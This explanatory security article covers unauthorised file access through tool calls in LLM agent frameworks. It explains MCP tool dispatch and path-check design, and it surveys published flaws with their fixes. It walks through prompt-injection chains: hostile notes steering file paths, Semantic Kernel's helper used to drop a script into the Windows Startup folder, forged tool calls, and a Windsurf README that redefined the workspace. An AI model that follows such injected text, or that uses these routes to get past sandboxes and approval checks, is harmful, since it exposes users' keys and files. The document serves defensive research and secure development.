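# Unauthorised file access through tool calls in LLM agent frameworks

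## How a model's tool call reaches a file

Unauthorised file access through tool calls is a class of security flaw in large language model (LLM) agents. An LLM on its own only produces text. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or opening a file, and other software carries them out. The flaw appears when that software opens a file outside the user's permission or the tool's stated limits. An attacker can then read or change files on somebody else's machine by writing text that the model reads, without first running code there.

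Part of this problem is old. Microsoft, whose security researchers look for such flaws in agent software, compares the situation to the early years of the web, when applications passed visitors' input straight into database queries and file operations. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) separates traditional threats that AI amplifies from attacks that are new. File access flaws have elements of both. Most of the faulty checks would be familiar to a web developer of twenty years ago, but the input now arrives through a model that turns prose into function arguments.

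### One harmless request

Suppose a user, Ana, asks an agent on her laptop to "summarise notes.txt". The file is in the agent's workspace, `/home/ana/project`, which is the only directory she has opened to the agent. The agent's file operations should stay inside this workspace.

Before the model sees her sentence, the agent framework has to collect the available tools. The framework is the library or product that tells the model which tools exist, receives its tool calls and runs them. Some tools come with the framework, and others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), says that MCP originated in November 2024 at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and describes it as the de facto standard for communication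 among AI services.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard describes the exchange in *Tools* (2026). The client inside the agent sends a `tools/list` message, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally lists the parameters and their types. MCP's reference server for file access offers a tool named `read_text_file`. Its documentation, as copied on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a string input named `path` and two optional numbers for reading only the first or last lines.

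The framework sends these entries to the model together with Ana's sentence. The model first returns a tool call, a structured request that contains, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, an identifier, the name of a tool and an object with the arguments. Nothing has touched the disk yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's schema and, later, the result, but not the tool's code.

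Next the framework dispatches the call. It looks up the name and hands the arguments to the matching function or, where the tool belongs to an MCP server, forwards them. Trimmed to its essentials, the forwarded message looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_text_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/project/notes.txt" }
  }
}
```

A person could still intervene at this point. The MCP standard recommends, but does not require, that clients show the user the inputs before the call and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, so an agent that never asks can still follow the protocol.

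The message then reaches the tool handler, the code that runs when a tool call arrives. In the simplest case, the handler asks the operating system to open the file named in the string. The operating system checks only whether the account running the process may read the file. It has no information about Ana's request, the model or the workspace. If the process runs under Ana's account, it can open whatever Ana can open, including her login keys and her browser's saved data. Unless someone has also confined the process at the operating system level, the workspace restriction is only as reliable as the handler or framework code that enforces it.

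Finally, the handler returns the file's contents, and the framework adds them to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. The model can then write the summary or return another tool call, in which case the framework repeats the loop.

The file system that a tool call reaches depends on where the handler runs. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the developer's application executes from tools that run on Anthropic's own servers, such as its code execution tool. When the application executes the tool, the path usually names a file on the host, which here means the machine running the agent process. (Writers on MCP also use "host" for the application around the model.) A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps code or file operations away from the host. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source agent framework, can send Python code to a cloud sandbox with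 its own file system, where the same path would name a different file or none. Files still have to move between the sandbox and the host, and the helper functions that move them run on the host.

### The same request with a hostile document

The notes could instead have come by email from a stranger and contain, among the meeting dates, a sentence asking any model that reads them for the contents of another file. The framework would still send the same tool list, the model would return the same call, and the handler would open the same `notes.txt`. But once the result was added, the context would contain both Ana's sentence and the stranger's as text. If the model treated the stranger's sentence as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, its next tool call might contain a path that the stranger chose.

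An attacker can also type such text directly. This matters a great deal when a company runs the agent on its own server and opens it to the public, because the files belong to the company rather than the user. It matters little on a laptop whose user owns the files.

The table below separates what attacker text can influence in this trace from what it cannot.

| Part of the trace | Who or what sets it | Open to attacker text? |
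|---|---|---|
| Tool list and schemas | Developer of the framework or MCP server | No |
| Which tool runs, and how often | Model | Yes |
| `path` and the line counts in a read | Model | Yes |
| Destination and content in a write | Model | Yes |
| Allowed directories | User or operator, through configuration | No |
| Handler code | Developer | No |
| Rights of the operating-system account | Operator | No |

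*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in MCP servers, uses a similar threat model. Its attacker controls only text that the agent processes, either in the chat or in material the agent handles during a task. The attacker does not call the server's functions directly or tamper with messages between client and server. The owner of a malicious MCP server, who writes the tool descriptions and the handlers, is a different and stronger attacker.

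The limits in the right-hand column do restrict the attacker. A call to a tool that is not on the list should produce an "unknown tool" error, so attacker text cannot invoke a function that the developer never offered. Within those limits, the attacker may get several attempts, because the MCP standard says clients should pass errors from failed tool executions back to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is useful when Ana misspells a file name, but a handler that refuses one path may then receive another, so its path check has to block every variant of a forbidden path.

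### Why "string" is not a permission

Security analysts use three terms to describe this kind of flaw. A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program. A sink is a sensitive operation that the data can reach, here a call such as Python's `open` or JavaScript's `fs.readFile`. Taint is the mark that an analysis puts on data from a source and tracks through assignments and function calls. If tainted data reaches a sink without passing a check that makes it safe, the analysis reports a possible flaw.

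In an agent, untrusted data enters with the document, two steps before the handler. The model stands between the document and the handler, and no line of code connects a sentence in `notes.txt` to the value of `path`. Sun and colleagues therefore place the source at the tool handler's parameters and treat everything that arrives there as tainted. Microsoft likewise tells developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled input.

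The schema constrains only the form of that input. If a parameter is of type string, `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` is valid, and so is the path of Ana's private login key. A schema can go somewhat further, with a pattern or a fixed list of permitted values, but permission depends on which directory Ana opened, what she asked for, and where the path leads once the operating system has resolved it, none of which the text of the argument contains. The NSA makes the same point with the example of a mathematics tool, in which an attacker manipulates a "context" parameter to cause file operations while the mathematical input and output both look valid. It advises validating against the intended context of the call as well as the schema.

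Sun and colleagues found a working case in lanhu-mcp, an MCP server with a tool for project messages. The tool accepts a web address, declared as a string, and the handler extracts a project number from it. The developer assumed this value would be numeric, but the handler joins it into a file path without checking. A value containing directory steps such as `../` can therefore lead outside the intended folder, a flaw known as path traversal. Sun and colleagues disclosed their findings to the affected developers and listed the flaw's CVE identifier, the public number given to a published flaw, as pending.

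In one round of testing in the same case, the model replaced the suspicious value with an ordinary project number, and the attack failed. The researchers' software revised the request in response, and within five rounds the handler had read a file outside its folder. Models can stop crude attacks by changing arguments, but this is a poor substitute for a check in the handler. The test software could see which values reached the file operation. An attacker usually cannot see this on a victim's machine, but anyone can practise on a private copy of an open-source server.

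The MCP standard requires servers to validate all tool inputs and implement proper access controls, but it leaves this to whoever writes the server. Sun and colleagues point out that MCP specifies the format of a call and does not enforce privilege boundaries. A server with no path check can therefore still exchange valid MCP messages.

### Intended access, crossed boundaries and code execution

An attacker's text can cause a file to be opened even when the program isn't broken. Anthropic (2026) offers an extension that lets Claude read and write local files through MCP's reference file server. The server has fourteen tools, including `write_file` and `move_file`, and according to its documentation, it restricts all file operations to the allowed directories. When `read_text_file` opens a file inside one of them, the tool is working as intended, even if a sentence in a stranger's document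 prompted the call. Ana may well object to that read, and whether it counts as a flaw is disputed. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is a privileged operation.

An older version of the same server could cross its stated boundary, which is a clearer case of unauthorised access. OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025), a database entry for CVE-2025-53110, records that the server could give access to unintended files whose paths began with the path of an allowed directory. In Ana's case, the server could have treated a neighbouring folder named `/home/ana/project-old` as part of `/home/ana/project`. The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01.

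Code execution can reach files without a file tool. Microsoft found that the default search filter of Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which looks up records by similarity, inserted a value from the model into a line of Python and ran it with `eval()`. Because `eval()` executes text as code, a single injected prompt could start a program on the host. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.4 as affected and 1.39.4 as the fix.

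Unsafe file access needs a different remedy from that flaw. A developer can remove `eval()` from a search filter, but an agent that works on documents or code has to open files, so the developer has to restrict correctly which ones it can open. Careful quoting does not help, because it only stops a shell from reading part of an argument as a command, and a hostile path can be well formed and still name the wrong file. Developers also have many file operations to restrict. The list of sinks that Sun and colleagues compiled for their scanner assigns 69 of its 93 JavaScript and TypeScript functions to path traversal, and 133 of its 274 Python functions. These figures count functions that a program can use to access files, not flaws in existing servers.

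File access is also harder to notice. Microsoft's published queries for finding attacks on Semantic Kernel hosts search for suspicious child processes, such as a command shell started by the agent, but a handler that reads a key file starts no new process. It makes the same system call, under the same account, as it would to read `notes.txt`. The file's contents then go into the model's context, and a later tool call can send them elsewhere. Writes can do more lasting damage because a file in the right place may later run as a program, as Microsoft showed with a second flaw in Semantic Kernel.

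## Functions exposed to the model by mistake

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, came from one misplaced line of code that added a file-saving helper to the list of tools Semantic Kernel sends to the model. Attacker text cannot add entries to this list, but a framework's own developers can do so by accident because registering a tool takes so little code.

### How a function becomes a tool

Writing a schema by hand for every tool is tedious, so frameworks commonly generate it from the code. In Python, the developer marks a function by putting a decorator, a line that begins with `@`, above it. In C#, the developer uses an attribute in square brackets, such as Semantic Kernel's `[KernelFunction]`. When the developer registers the surrounding class, the framework finds the marked functions, reads their names, parameters and types, and builds the entries for the tool list. Microsoft reworked the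 equivalent decorator in Semantic Kernel's Python version to use Python's annotations, the type notes beside parameters.

Here is a made-up example:

```python
class SalesReports:
    @tool
    def list_reports(self, month: str):
        """List the reports for one month."""

    @tool
    def save_report(self, report_id: str, local_path: str):
        """Save a report to a local file."""

    def delete_report(self, report_id: str):
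        """Delete a report."""
```

The model can call the first two functions but not the third. If the programmer wrote `save_report` for a button in the application, the second `@tool` is a mistake, but the button still works and the tests still pass. The model may never call the function until someone suggests it in text the model reads.

The programming language's access controls don't prevent this mistake. In C#, `public` and `private` determine which other code may call a function, and a helper for application developers has to be public. In this style of registration, a separate line above the function determines whether the model may call it.

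Developers also register tools in bulk. A Semantic Kernel plugin is a named group of functions, and Microsoft's *Python Kernel Updates* explains that `add_plugin` can take a directory from which the framework loads the plugin. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, an open-source agent toolkit from Amazon Web Services (AWS), an agent's `tools` setting accepts tool names, file paths, imported Python modules and decorated functions. All tools are available to the agent unless the developer supplies a list, in which case it gets only those tools.

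Bulk registration is convenient, but it exposes every function the plugin's author has marked, including any added in a later release, so the tool list can grow without a change to the application's own code. Printing the final list that the framework sends to the model is a quick way to find unintended entries.

### The download helper in Semantic Kernel

The misplaced attribute was in `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which sends an agent's Python code to the cloud sandbox, an Azure Container Apps dynamic session. Microsoft says the plugin's security model relied entirely on the boundary between this sandbox and the host. The plugin's upload and download helpers move files across that boundary, such as a spreadsheet for the code to read or a chart for the application to save.

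In the .NET software development kit (SDK), the download helper `DownloadFileAsync` had a `[KernelFunction]` attribute, which Microsoft says was accidental. The framework therefore exposed the function to the model, along with a schema of its parameters. The `localFilePath` parameter determined where `File.WriteAllBytes()` would save the data on the host, and the helper did not validate this path or restrict it to particular directories.

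The code was fairly ordinary for a developer's helper. Library functions often save a file wherever the caller asks, and the expected caller here was the application's programmer, not a model. Most of the harm would have been prevented either by not registering the helper as a tool, so that the model could not call it, or by restricting its writes to a single download folder.

The upload function had a similar flaw in the opposite direction. In both the Python and .NET SDKs, it accepted any local path, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy a login key or other credentials from the host into the sandbox. The attacker would not necessarily have the key at that point, since the sandbox belongs to the agent's operator. But code written by the model could now read the key, and that code's output normally goes back into the model's context.

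### From the sandbox to the startup folder

Microsoft's researchers combined the download helper with `ExecuteCode`, the tool the plugin is supposed to offer. An injected prompt first instructed the agent to create a malicious script in the sandbox, where it could not affect the host. A second injected instruction had the model call `DownloadFileAsync` with a destination in the host's Windows Startup folder, and the helper copied the script there from the sandbox. Windows runs the contents of that folder when the user signs in, so the script ran on the host at the next sign-in.

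The agent transferred the file by calling two registered tools with valid arguments, using a route built into the plugin, so it did not have to break the sandbox. A stronger container would not have prevented this, because the dangerous write happened on the host.

The chain requires a Windows host, a way for the attacker's text to reach the model, a model that follows the instructions, and an account that can write to the startup folder. Somebody must also sign in, which may happen every morning on a laptop but rarely on a server. Infrequent sign-ins give a server only limited protection, because the helper would write anywhere the account could, and files in other locations may also run later.

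The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. Microsoft's queries for suspicious child processes may miss the script, because Windows starts it rather than the agent, possibly days later. A defender is more likely to notice the write itself, and Microsoft says endpoint monitoring should detect an agent dropping scripts into Startup folders. Microsoft describes the chain as its researchers' own work and reports no attack on a customer.

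### The fix and the versions that contain it

Microsoft removed the attribute from `DownloadFileAsync`. The function no longer appears in the model's tool list, so the model cannot call it, and this alone breaks the chain. The drawback is modest, in that an application now needs its own code to save a file from the sandbox.

That code could still pass on a path that came from a user or a model, so Microsoft added the function `ValidateLocalPathForDownload()`. It resolves relative parts such as `../` to get the absolute path, which Microsoft calls canonicalization, then checks the result against an allowlist of permitted directories.

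It is less clear whether the model can still call the upload function after the upgrade. Microsoft says the updates remove the model's ability to trigger "these functions", in the plural, but describes removing an attribute only from the download helper. It also describes the new upload checks as opt-in, so upgrading alone does not switch them on. Developers who use the plugin should check the tool list for an upload function after upgrading, and set the permitted directories whether or not they find one.

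For users who cannot upgrade, GitHub's security advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), recommends a function invocation filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs before it calls a function. The filter should check `localFilePath` against an allowlist in every call to `DownloadFileAsync` or `UploadFileAsync`. This is weaker than the patch because the model can still call the download helper, and only the filter restricts which paths it can use.

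Public records give different versions as the first safe .NET release. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026), gave 1.70.0 when it appeared on 6 February 2026. GitHub's advisory, as revised on 20 February, gives 1.71.0, and Microsoft's account describes every version before 1.71.0 as vulnerable. Developers should therefore require 1.71.0 or later.

Developers should also check which package they are upgrading. The advisory's text names `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core` as the fixed package, but its machine-readable data lists `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core`. Dependency scanners use the machine-readable data, so they could pass a project that has updated the second package but still uses an old version of the first. Upgrading both to 1.71.0 avoids this problem.

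For Python, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) lists all releases through 1.39.2 as affected and 1.39.3 as the fix. The entry's title and description mention only the .NET SDK, but Microsoft's account of the upload flaw gives a likely reason for including Python. Python users are better off with 1.39.4, which also fixes the `eval()` flaw in the search filter.

Neither GitHub nor OSV records when the problem entered the code. Microsoft (2025) had reworked the plugin's public interface, including all its kernel functions, by May 2025, about nine months before the advisory. If the attribute was already in place, that work did not uncover it.

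Ponte (2026), in *The Orchestration Trust Gap*, claims that attackers can evade the patch. Microsoft has not confirmed this. Ponte says it closed his report as "Developer Error", and it describes the flaw as fixed without mentioning his claim. The .NET versions he names as his target, 1.47.0 to 1.48.0, predate the fix in 1.71.0. An appendix lists a demonstration on 1.74.0, in which a model overwrote an application's source file, but the entry does not mention `SessionsPythonPlugin`. Ponte also treats the patch as a filter on the text of arguments, whereas Microsoft says it removed the function from the model's list. His tests may well show that such filters are fragile, but they are poor evidence that the model can still call `DownloadFileAsync` in 1.71.0.

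### Tool calls that no model made

In Semantic Kernel, the attacker had to persuade the model to call the exposed function. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, found agent software in which an attacker could bypass the model, and presented the work as CoreBreak at Black Hat in August 2026. Products from AWS, Google and Vercel accepted data shaped like a tool call without checking that a model had produced it (The Hacker News, 2026). In several of the attacks the model never ran, so system prompts and content filters could not stop them. The attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed, which puts files at risk wherever those tools include file access.

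According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a logged-in user of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for agents, could put a tool call in the last message of a request, and the service could run the named tool directly. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), according to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could insert events into a session's history could forge the confirmation that allows a tool to run. The kit did not check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it required confirmation, or whether the arguments matched the original call. In the same release, Google also fixed a flaw that let function calls in a user's own messages run registered tools.

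Vercel's flaws, like the one in Semantic Kernel, lay in the connection between a sandbox and its host. They affected the packages that connect its AI SDK to two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* covers Codex, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers OpenCode. In both, the software that relays tool requests to the host trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Untrusted code in the sandbox could meet that condition and call the host's tools. (NVD's description of the Codex flaw names the OpenCode package by mistake. The Hacker News matched the packages and numbers against GitHub's advisories.)

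| Software | What the attacker needed | What the fix does | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Authenticated access to the `InvokeHarness` interface | Rejects tool calls that the caller puts in the last message | In the service, as of 31 July 2026 |
| Google ADK for Python | A way to insert or alter session events | Checks the tool and matches the confirmation to the recorded call | Version 2.5.0 |
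| Vercel harness for Codex | Code running in a Linux sandbox, and an active session with a host tool | Requires a one-time authorisation that matches a call from the model | Version 1.0.29 |
| Vercel harness for OpenCode | The same | The same | Version 1.0.28 |

AWS's fix covers its managed service but not Strands, the open-source code that AgentCore's harness is built on, according to Ingber and Ivgi. Strands skips the model when the latest message contains a tool call, and The Hacker News found that the main code still did this on 5 August 2026. A proposal to remove this behaviour had ended in June without being merged. Not every Strands application is vulnerable, because an attacker also needs a way to submit structured messages or alter the stored history. Ingber and Ivgi said AWS considers preventing this the customer's responsibility. The Strands documentation now warns that whoever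 writes such a tool call chooses the tool and its arguments, and tells developers to build the message history from their own application rather than from input a caller can influence.

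## Path checks that are missing or wrong

Removing a function from the tool list only helps when the model does not need it. If an agent needs a file tool, the handler has to check each path. A correct check takes only a few lines of Python, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers reported missing or faulty checks in at least seven agent products, including Anthropic's reference file server for MCP.

### A correct check, step by step

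Suppose the workspace is `/work/app` and a tool call arrives with a path from the model. The handler should take these steps in order:

1. Join the path to the workspace, so that `notes.txt` becomes `/work/app/notes.txt`.
2. Resolve the result to its canonical path. This is the absolute path left after the program has worked out every `..`, which means "go up one directory", and followed every symbolic link, a file system entry that points somewhere else.
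3. Split the canonical paths of the file and the workspace at their slashes. The file's path must begin with all of the workspace's components, here `work` and then `app`.
4. Open the file at its canonical path if it passes, and return an error if it doesn't.

In Python, a handler that reads text files could look like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def read_in_workspace(workspace, requested):
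    root = Path(workspace).resolve()
    target = (root / requested).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(root):
        raise PermissionError("Path is outside the workspace")
    return target.read_text()
```

The `/` operator joins two paths, `resolve()` produces the canonical path, and `is_relative_to()` compares the components of two paths only as text. If the programmer forgot to resolve the target, `is_relative_to()` would therefore accept `/work/app/../secret.txt`. The workspace path needs resolving too. If `/work` were a symbolic link, the file's canonical path would start somewhere else, and the handler would refuse every legitimate request.

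The table shows the results of this check and two weaker ones on four paths. Each path has the same destination in every column, so only the comparison differs.

| Path from the model | Canonical path | No check | String begins with `/work/app` | Component comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | `/work/app/notes.txt` | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| `../secret.txt` | `/work/secret.txt` | Opens | Refuses | Refuses |
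| `/etc/passwd` | `/etc/passwd` | Opens | Refuses | Refuses |
| `../app-old/key` | `/work/app-old/key` | Opens | Opens | Refuses |

The string comparison gets the last row wrong because the string `/work/app-old/key` starts with the workspace path, `/work/app`. Splitting both paths at the slashes shows that `app-old` and `app` are different directories.

In the row for `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts, joining the path to the workspace gives a path outside the workspace, because Python discards the left-hand path when the right-hand one is absolute. In JavaScript, `path.resolve` does the same but `path.join` keeps both parts, so a developer can't assume that joining paths has the same effect everywhere.

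PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, had this problem in tools that read an agent's saved history and terminal logs. According to GitLab's advisory *GHSA-22cj-m4wf-fv2c*, the code joined the `run_id` argument to a base directory without rejecting absolute paths or `..`. A reviewer who checked only parameters named `path` would have missed the flaw. The code also added fixed file extensions, so a caller could read only `.jsonl` and `.log` files, but logs can contain passwords and keys.

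A program that compares strings before it resolves the path also wrongly accepts `../secret.txt`, because `/work/app/../secret.txt` begins with `/work/app`. Changing the path after the check can also undo it, for example by expanding `~` to the user's home directory or decoding `%2e` to a full stop. Another process may also swap a file or symbolic link after the check but before the program opens the file, which requires separate protection.

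### Directories that no code enforced

Langroid, a Python framework for LLM applications, did not confine its `ReadFileTool` and `WriteFileTool` to the directory set in `curr_dir`. The code only made `curr_dir` the process's working directory and then opened whatever path the caller supplied. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50181*, the tools appear to treat that directory as the limit for file operations.

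A working directory only sets where relative paths start. If `curr_dir` is `/work/app`, the path `notes.txt` refers to the intended file, so a developer who tests only with such names will see nothing wrong. But `../secret.txt` refers to a file one level up, and an absolute path bypasses the working directory. An attacker could use these paths to read and write files outside `curr_dir` in any application that offers the tools to an agent or lets users control the tool calls.

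Langroid's code neither resolved the file path nor compared it with the allowed directory. Version 0.64.0 fixed the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-50181* (2026), published on 9 July.

Agno, another Python framework, has `PythonTools`, which lets a model read, save and run Python files. Developers can set a `base_dir` for them. Ali Raza reported to Agno on 7 January 2026 that the code joined each file name to this directory with `self.base_dir.joinpath(file_name)` but never checked that the resulting path stayed inside it. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, published the correspondence. The mistake is easy to make because `joinpath` puts the trusted directory first, and the result is correct for an ordinary file name.

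VulnCheck's *Agno PythonTools Path Traversal via joinpath file_name argument* lists three tools that accepted such paths: `read_file`, `save_to_file` and `run_python_file`. An attacker could therefore use the rights of the account running the process to read or write files elsewhere on the host, and to run Python files that the developer never meant the agent to touch.

Agno's *Safer defaults* (2026), a release note dated 8 January, announced that the `PythonTools` and `MLXTranscribeTools` toolkits would stay within their base directory by default. It described this as a breaking change because some applications had relied on reaching other directories. Those applications can turn the protection off by setting `restrict_to_base_dir=False`, so anyone who takes over an existing Agno project should search the code for that setting.

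The public records took much longer to appear. OSV's *CVE-2026-76832* (2026) is dated 19 August, more than seven months after the report. Until then, a dependency scanner that relied on CVE records could not flag the flaw in an old copy of Agno. VulnCheck identifies the affected code by a commit (a snapshot in the project's history) rather than a release number. HOL's *CVE-2026-76832*, a secondary write-up, gives 2.3.24 as the first fixed version.

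Agno's fix restricts where Python files can be, but not what their code does. A script that the model writes and runs in `base_dir` can still call `open()` on any file the account can read. The path check is useful protection for an application that offers the model only `read_file`, but an application that lets the model run its own Python also needs a sandbox.

### Checks that tested the wrong thing

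PraisonAI's main file tools had a path check, but two of its steps were in the wrong order. The check was meant to reject any path containing `..`. According to OSV's *GHSA-693f-pf34-72c5* (2026), a copy of the original advisory, the code searched for `..` only after passing the path to Python's `normpath()`, which cancels each `..` against the directory before it.

A check that searches a path for `..` can miss files outside the workspace if the program calls `normpath()` first. For example, `normpath()` turns `/work/app/../secret.txt` into `/work/secret.txt`, so the search finds no `..` and the tool opens a file outside the workspace.

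According to CVELogic's *PraisonAI Has Path Traversal in FileTools* (2026), the flaw affected eight operations: reading, writing, listing, inspecting, copying, moving, deleting and downloading files. The advisory's examples of readable files include a user's private login key and `/etc/shadow`, where Linux stores password hashes. On a normal Linux system, however, only an administrator's account can open `/etc/shadow`.

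The advisory proposes searching for `..` before calling `normpath()` instead of after it. This would stop the path above, but the search only detects hostile paths that contain `..`. The path `/etc/passwd` would still pass unless the code also checked whether it leads into a workspace, as the component comparison does. The advisory also notes that neither `normpath()` nor `abspath()`, the other function in the check, resolves symbolic links.

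GitLab's *CVE-2026-35615* (2026) refers to PraisonAI release 4.5.113, which appears to contain the fix. Users should install the newest release rather than 4.5.113, because researchers later found other PraisonAI file tools with no effective check.

Anthropic's filesystem MCP server came closer to a correct check than PraisonAI or Agno. The `../app-old/key` row of the table shows the server's flaw. The Embrace The Red security blog post *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* traces this flaw to the `validatePath` function, which compared paths with JavaScript's `.startsWith`. The developers assumed that any path beginning with an allowed directory's name was inside that directory.

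Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported the flaw, CVE-2025-53110, and described it in *EscapeRoute*. On its own, the flaw only exposes neighbouring directories whose names start with the full name of the allowed one, such as `app-old`, `app-backup` or `app2` beside `app`. People do name folders this way, and old copies and backups are likely places to find forgotten keys, but the flaw doesn't give access to `/etc/passwd` or the rest of the disk. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a second flaw in the same server, involving symbolic links, that lets an attacker leave the allowed directories entirely.

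A developer could fix the comparison by adding a slash to the end of the allowed directory, since `/work/app-old/key` does not begin with `/work/app/`. The code then needs a special case for requests for the directory itself, because `/work/app` has no final slash. Comparing path components avoids the special case. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists 0.6.3 as the fixed version for the older release series, while OSV lists 0.6.4. GitLab's entry advises everyone to upgrade to 2025.7.1.

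### Tools and commands outside the check

A framework's developers can write a good path check and forget to call it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, has several file tools. One of them, `apply_patch`, makes a set of edits described in a block of text. The paths of the files to be changed are inside that text, where a programmer may overlook them.

OpenClaw's `apply_patch` tool was meant to work only in the configured workspace. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24670 · Git+2 · Openclaw* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.2.14 did not enforce this limit when resolving paths, and that the tool accepted both `../` sequences and absolute paths. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32060* (2026), an attacker could write or delete files outside the workspace if the user had enabled `apply_patch` and was running the agent without a file system sandbox. Version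 2026.2.14 fixes the flaw.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw using automated code analysis. Kennedy (2026) also reports in *AI SAST Finding* that the model's refusals did not reliably prevent the call.

The repair did not cover every route to `apply_patch`. OSV's *GHSA-h9xm-j4qg-fvpg* (2026) concerns an optional configuration in which OpenClaw runs with a sandbox that has extra directories attached. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25464 · Npm · Openclaw*, the tool used the sandbox to resolve the path (the algorithm's second step) but did not apply the workspace test (the third step) that OpenClaw's other file tools used. This configuration is off by default. Version 2026.2.23 adds the missing test, although users can still disable it with the `workspaceOnly` setting.

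Soon afterwards the developers fixed a similar problem in the code that saves output from OpenClaw's browser, which could write outside its intended directories in versions up to 2026.3.1. This time they applied the same rules to the browser code and the related code for installing skills, which are add-ons for the agent. GitLab's *GHSA-3pxq-f3cp-jmxp* (2026) describes these rules as a canonical path check combined with verification of the file descriptor, the operating system's handle for an open file. Shared code like this is probably the best protection against forgotten checks, because a new tool gets the check by default and a reviewer has only one function to inspect.

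PraisonAI's later flaws show the risk of leaving each tool to check paths itself. In June 2026, two months after the advisory about the misplaced search for `..`, GitLab's *GHSA-29w3-p9w9-wc47* (2026) reported that the framework's `multiedit` tool had no path validation. An attacker who could influence the tool's arguments could read credentials and overwrite files anywhere the account had access.

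Another group of PraisonAI tools, `CODE_TOOLS`, enforced a workspace only if the application had first called `set_workspace()`. The official examples call it, and the reporter of the flaw, CVE-2026-56839, did not dispute that a configured workspace is effective. But if a developer left out the call, the tools ran without a workspace limit and gave no error. GitLab notes that PraisonAI had already fixed a comparable flaw in its Python interface by defaulting to the current directory. This is better than no limit, but the protection depends on where the process starts. A background service on Linux often starts in `/`, the directory that contains every file on the machine. A tool can avoid this problem by refusing to run until someone sets a workspace.

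Coding agents can also get around a file tool's check because they can usually run shell commands. Users can approve each command by hand, but NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that constant requests slow developers down and lead them to approve without looking. Products therefore tend to approve some commands automatically, and read-only commands seem obvious candidates.

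In September 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer disclosed a flaw in Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French AI company Mistral. An expansion of the agent's `_READ_ONLY_COMMANDS_POSIX` list had added 31 commands with no path check. According to HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub*, the agent could use them on files anywhere on the host without asking the user. The developers seem to have assumed that a command is safe if it changes nothing, but an attacker who wants a private key only needs to read the file.

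HiddenLayer's summary of the flaw, CVE-2026-87988, doesn't list a fixed version. Users should check Mistral's release notes for one and should not rely on Vibe's workspace limit for shell commands until they find it.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake in its own coding agent, Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) reports that an overly broad list of safe commands let an attacker read a file and send its contents over the network, both without the user's confirmation. The attacker first had to get untrusted text into the model's context. Anthropic distributed the fix through automatic updates and retired versions before 1.0.24.

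Adding a path check to shell commands is harder than adding one to a file tool. A file tool receives one path in a known parameter, but a command line can contain several paths, as well as variables and wildcards. The shell turns those variables and wildcards into paths only when it runs the command, after the agent has made its decision. A check that reads the command's text may therefore approve one path while the shell opens another. The operating system receives the final path, because the shell has already filled in the name by the time a program asks to open a file. NVIDIA's security team recommends preventing reads outside the workspace. It treats blocking writes there as mandatory, along with network restrictions, which limit what an attacker can do with a file the agent has read.

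### A workspace that the prompt could redefine

Windsurf, an AI code editor, was vulnerable to hidden text that misstated the boundaries of its workspace. In a test described in HiddenLayer's *Path Traversal in File Tools Allowing Arbitrary Filesystem Access* (2025), researchers hid instructions in a comment in a project's README file, which coding agents often read first. The hidden text falsely stated that the workspace was the whole C: drive. The agent then read a file in an unrelated directory and overwrote it with its `write_to_file` tool.

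HiddenLayer does not explain how Windsurf's tools handled paths. They may have had no boundary check, in which case the false statement only helped to persuade the model, or they may have relied on a workspace path that passed through the model's context. Either way, the fix is to take the workspace path from the editor's own configuration, which text in a README cannot alter, and have the handler check every path against it.

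The attack worked even with automatic execution switched off and `write_to_file` on the deny list. A user who chose both settings would reasonably expect the editor to ask before writing a file, or to refuse. The settings may have applied only to terminal commands and not to the editor's built-in file tools. If so, the editor accepted a deny-list entry that had no effect, and an error message would have been more useful.

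It is unclear whether the flaw, CVE-2025-62353, has been patched. HiddenLayer lists version 1.12.12 and older as affected, while GCVE's *GHSA-gxc9-77c7-jmqm* (2025) lists all versions. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-62353* (2025) lists no solution or workaround from the vendor. In an advisory on a related Windsurf flaw, HiddenLayer (2025) says it emailed the company on 1 August 2025, wrote again two weeks later and still had no response on 18 September. It published on 17 October.

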